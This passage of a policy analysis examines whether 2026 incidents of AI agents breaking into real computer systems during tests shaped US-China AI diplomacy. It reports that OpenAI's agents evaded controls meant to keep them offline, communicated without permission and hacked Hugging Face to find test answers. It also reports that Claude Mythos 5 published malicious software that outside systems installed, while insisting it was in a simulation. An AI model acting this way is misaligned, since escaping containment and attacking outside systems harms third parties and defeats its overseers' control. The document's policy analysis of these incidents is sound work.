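A single exercise can also change minds. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The ending shocked participants and helped move US policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. It would have shocked them just as much if it had been a fluke, which is a good reason to replay a scenario before basing policy on its outcome.

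## Did real warning signs in 2026 bring Washington and Beijing together?

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during tests. Most of the news came out over the summer, when American and Chinese officials were already preparing to talk about AI. By the end of November the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but not to slow down AI development or let each other carry out any checks.

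These events come closest to testing the exercises against reality, because governments saw real evidence of misalignment and had something to lose by acting on it. But they are only one case, with no comparison group, and the warning was much milder than 26 deaths in Los Angeles.

### Misalignment or faulty tests?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented case. During cybersecurity tests in July, AI agents running mainly on an unreleased research model got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

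The tests made this more likely. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards and given the models the task of breaking into software, though not into other companies. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

Even so, OpenAI calls the agents' actions misaligned, and its evidence supports this. OpenAI had not allowed these agents to communicate or go online, but they found ways to do both. At least one noted in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised. Many carried on for days after finding the right answer because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot".

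In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents that began with a human mistake. The test instructions told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise.

By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and withdrawn its view that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It now thought the models had dismissed evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly asserting that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still attacked unless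 the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued.

The faulty set-up explains how Claude reached the internet, but not everything it did there. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case that misconfiguration can't explain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

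Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September. The fact that a model got in doesn't show why it did, so these two cases add more to the number of incidents than to the evidence of misalignment.

None of these incidents was a full loss of control, since the companies could still stop their models. The incidents began in tests but harmed outsiders, so they fall between two levels of the Institute for Security and Technology's warning scale, one for controlled tests and one for systems already in use. Two governments using the scale could reasonably disagree about which level the incidents had reached.

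The evidence also took time to become clear. Anthropic took about six weeks to change its interpretation, even though it had the full transcripts and could rerun its own models. A rival government would have had neither advantage, and might well have settled on the more convenient interpretation.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

AI was on the diplomatic agenda before any of these incidents became public. Kelly and colleagues, the Americans who discussed loss of control in Shanghai and Beijing in April, recall that a newspaper profile of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent published during their trip confirmed that AI would be on the agenda when Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in May. The profile also described a standing effort in the administration to monitor AI risks, including runaway systems.

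Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Xi visited Washington later that week, and both governments then published texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The American text refers to "super intelligence", but this is Trump's preferred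 name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to superhuman systems.

The passages on AI don't define an incident or say how soon a government must report one. A week later, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that Washington still intended to propose an emergency system. The two sides had apparently agreed to have a channel without agreeing how it would work.

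Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", and no agreed text is available to settle which is right. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

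The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

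| Meeting | What governments put in writing | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing signed on AI | The leaders agreed to start government talks |
| Washington, September | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | The two countries should share "common goals and common threats" |
| Shenzhen, November | China's statement that AI should stay under human control | Some "joint guardrails" are needed; humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI |

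The September texts are therefore the firmest result of the year, but in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Erica Lonergan (2026) argues that even they are not arms control. She compares the dialogue and the channel with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps meant to make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. They may be useful in that way, but they have no enforcement or verification, and they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power between them.

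### What neither side gave up

A new American restriction on China's access to computing power took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been using data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely.

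The rule may slow AI development in China, but it isn't the kind of restraint studied in the exercises, because the United States gives up some chip sales but none of its lead. It could even make a joint pause harder to negotiate. In section five's bargaining example, with a 30% chance of an AI takeover and only China alarmed, raising the American chance of winning the race from 80% to 90% narrows the range of deals both sides would accept from 6 points to 3.

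The two leaders' public positions looked a little like that example. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). They differed again in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

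But Xi risks little by calling for human control, and he may do so without being alarmed about misalignment. Lonergan points out that Beijing also sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party's rule. In its latest five-year plan, China aims to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", which is hard to reconcile with a wish to stop AI development.

Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development, saying a slowdown would help China catch up, Sedensky (2026) reported in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their accounts. Some players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise reasoned the same way as Trump, although they had seen no AI misbehave. His case is harder to interpret than theirs because he also plays down the danger. Even if better evidence changed his mind about the danger, he might keep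 racing because of China.

Both sides were also discussing other competitive measures. In July, Quartz (2026) reported that Washington was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Chinese authorities were discussing whether to restrict foreign access to China's most capable models.

Officials also left chip export controls out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This probably made the channel easier to agree on, because neither side had to trade anything for it. It also meant that the talks could succeed without affecting the AI race between the two countries.

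### Whether the incidents caused the talks

OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face break-in probably did not prompt the US and China to plan AI talks for September. OpenAI made the disclosure on 21 July. That same day, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on several sources, that the two governments planned to discuss AI before Xi's visit. Since several people could already describe the plan, it was presumably made before the disclosure. Domino Theory also treats the September talks as a follow-up to the agreement in May.

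The incidents could still have affected what the talks produced. China's announcement in May mentioned only a dialogue, and the notification proposal came in September, after the disclosures. But the idea of an incident channel also predated the disclosures. Thornton and Sparkman (2026), in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*, recommended high-level channels for AI incidents after American and Chinese experts met on 11 May. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called for better communication about major AI incidents in a collection published in June, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao had also attended the May meeting, so the two proposals are not independent.

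At most, then, the disclosures made an existing proposal more urgent. There is some sign of this in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, which the Chinese scholar Xiao (2026) wrote on 3 September. Xiao cites the growing number of incidents involving the most advanced AI as a reason for dialogue, and finds it remarkable that the two countries had gone more than two years without official talks. The Chinese government may not share this reasoning, however.

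Bessent's stated reasons were more general: "common threats" and the need for greater transparency between the world's two leading AI powers. He may well have had the summer's break-ins in mind, but he didn't cite them in the remarks that Sedensky quotes. Chinese state media said only that Bessent and He had discussed issues relating to AI. The news that an OpenAI model had breached Australian government servers can't have prompted the proposal. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times that the news broke on the second day of Xi's visit, and Bessent had made the proposal several days earlier.

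The incidents may have pushed Washington toward talks with Beijing indirectly, through American politics. Biddle describes a flurry of calls for regulation after the disclosures, including a bill to require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. A president who didn't want to regulate AI companies could have preferred a channel to Beijing, because it responded to public worry without constraining anyone. This is a guess, since no official has given it as a reason.

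A better-supported explanation is that both governments wanted calmer relations and AI was a convenient subject. The experts at the May meeting saw stabilisation as the most realistic aim for the overall relationship. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China seemed to treat the earlier government dialogue on AI partly as a way to steady the relationship, much like past climate talks, whereas the American side saw it as a way to manage risk. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, notes in the June collection that the two sides had already agreed to keep cooperating on AI after their leaders met in Busan in 2025.

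The September summit offers a rough test of this explanation. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which the AI companies' disclosures gave them no obvious reason to do. If communication was also getting better on other subjects, a general improvement in relations probably explains much of the progress on AI. But armed forces use AI too, so the same fears may have encouraged both agreements.

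Suppose that without the incidents, a channel had a 50% chance of being on the September agenda and surviving the negotiations, and that the incidents raised this to 75%. They would then have made the difference in one out of three cases in which a channel appeared, so even a fairly large effect would leave it more likely than not that the channel would have appeared anyway. If the chance without the incidents was only 25%, and the chance with them was still 75%, they would have made the difference in two out of three cases. The documents don't show which starting chance is closer to the truth, though the earlier proposals and the planned talks are evidence for the higher one.

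### How 2026 compares with the exercises

Washington and Beijing took up communication more readily than pauses or verification, as players did in the exercises. The Robot Insurgency players wanted a back channel set up before any crisis, and the two governments have now agreed to set up an official channel without waiting for a disaster on the scale of the one in that exercise. There was no verification in 2026, and Intelligence Rising players had rarely made it a priority.

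Chinese and American participants in unofficial talks give reasons that fit the assurance game. Sun says that verification problems and a lack of strategic trust hold back discussion of nuclear weapons and AI, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, including loss of control. Thornton and Sparkman report that neither government seemed ready to make the first concession.

This match between the exercises and reality is weaker evidence than it looks. A channel requires almost nothing of governments, so they might set one up whether or not they were frightened. The theory in section two also predicts the lack of a pause after a mild warning. What happened in 2026 is therefore consistent both with the view that governments will never pause and with the view that they need a stronger warning.

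OpenAI did more than either government. After the incident it isolated the research model's weights, delayed its most advanced training runs and tightened its security, without waiting for a Chinese company to do the same. The delay was closer to the early pauses in Intelligence Rising than to holding back a finished system. OpenAI stayed in the race, as it was preparing to release a more capable model called Astra. Anthropic went further in words, saying it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing the most advanced AI.

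OpenAI's timeline also suggests how much an incident channel could achieve. One of its teams saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. The agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and an OpenAI alert flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI connected the two on 20 July and told the public the next day.

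An official line to Beijing could have saved a day or two at the end of this sequence, but it couldn't have shortened the eight days between the break-in and the alert, because Washington can't pass on news that an American company hasn't noticed. Faster warning would require better monitoring inside the companies and officials who can judge what the companies report. Similarly, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without government agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

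The government receiving the message would still have to believe it. Xiao warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, officials may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. OpenAI backed up its account by publishing a technical report, having the security firm CrowdStrike help check its findings, and giving METR and Redwood Research, two American AI safety organisations, enough access to publish their own investigation. This evidence is much harder to fake than a denial over a hotline. But if an American AI broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might not accept American investigators as independent, and the September agreement on a channel includes no commitment to investigate together.
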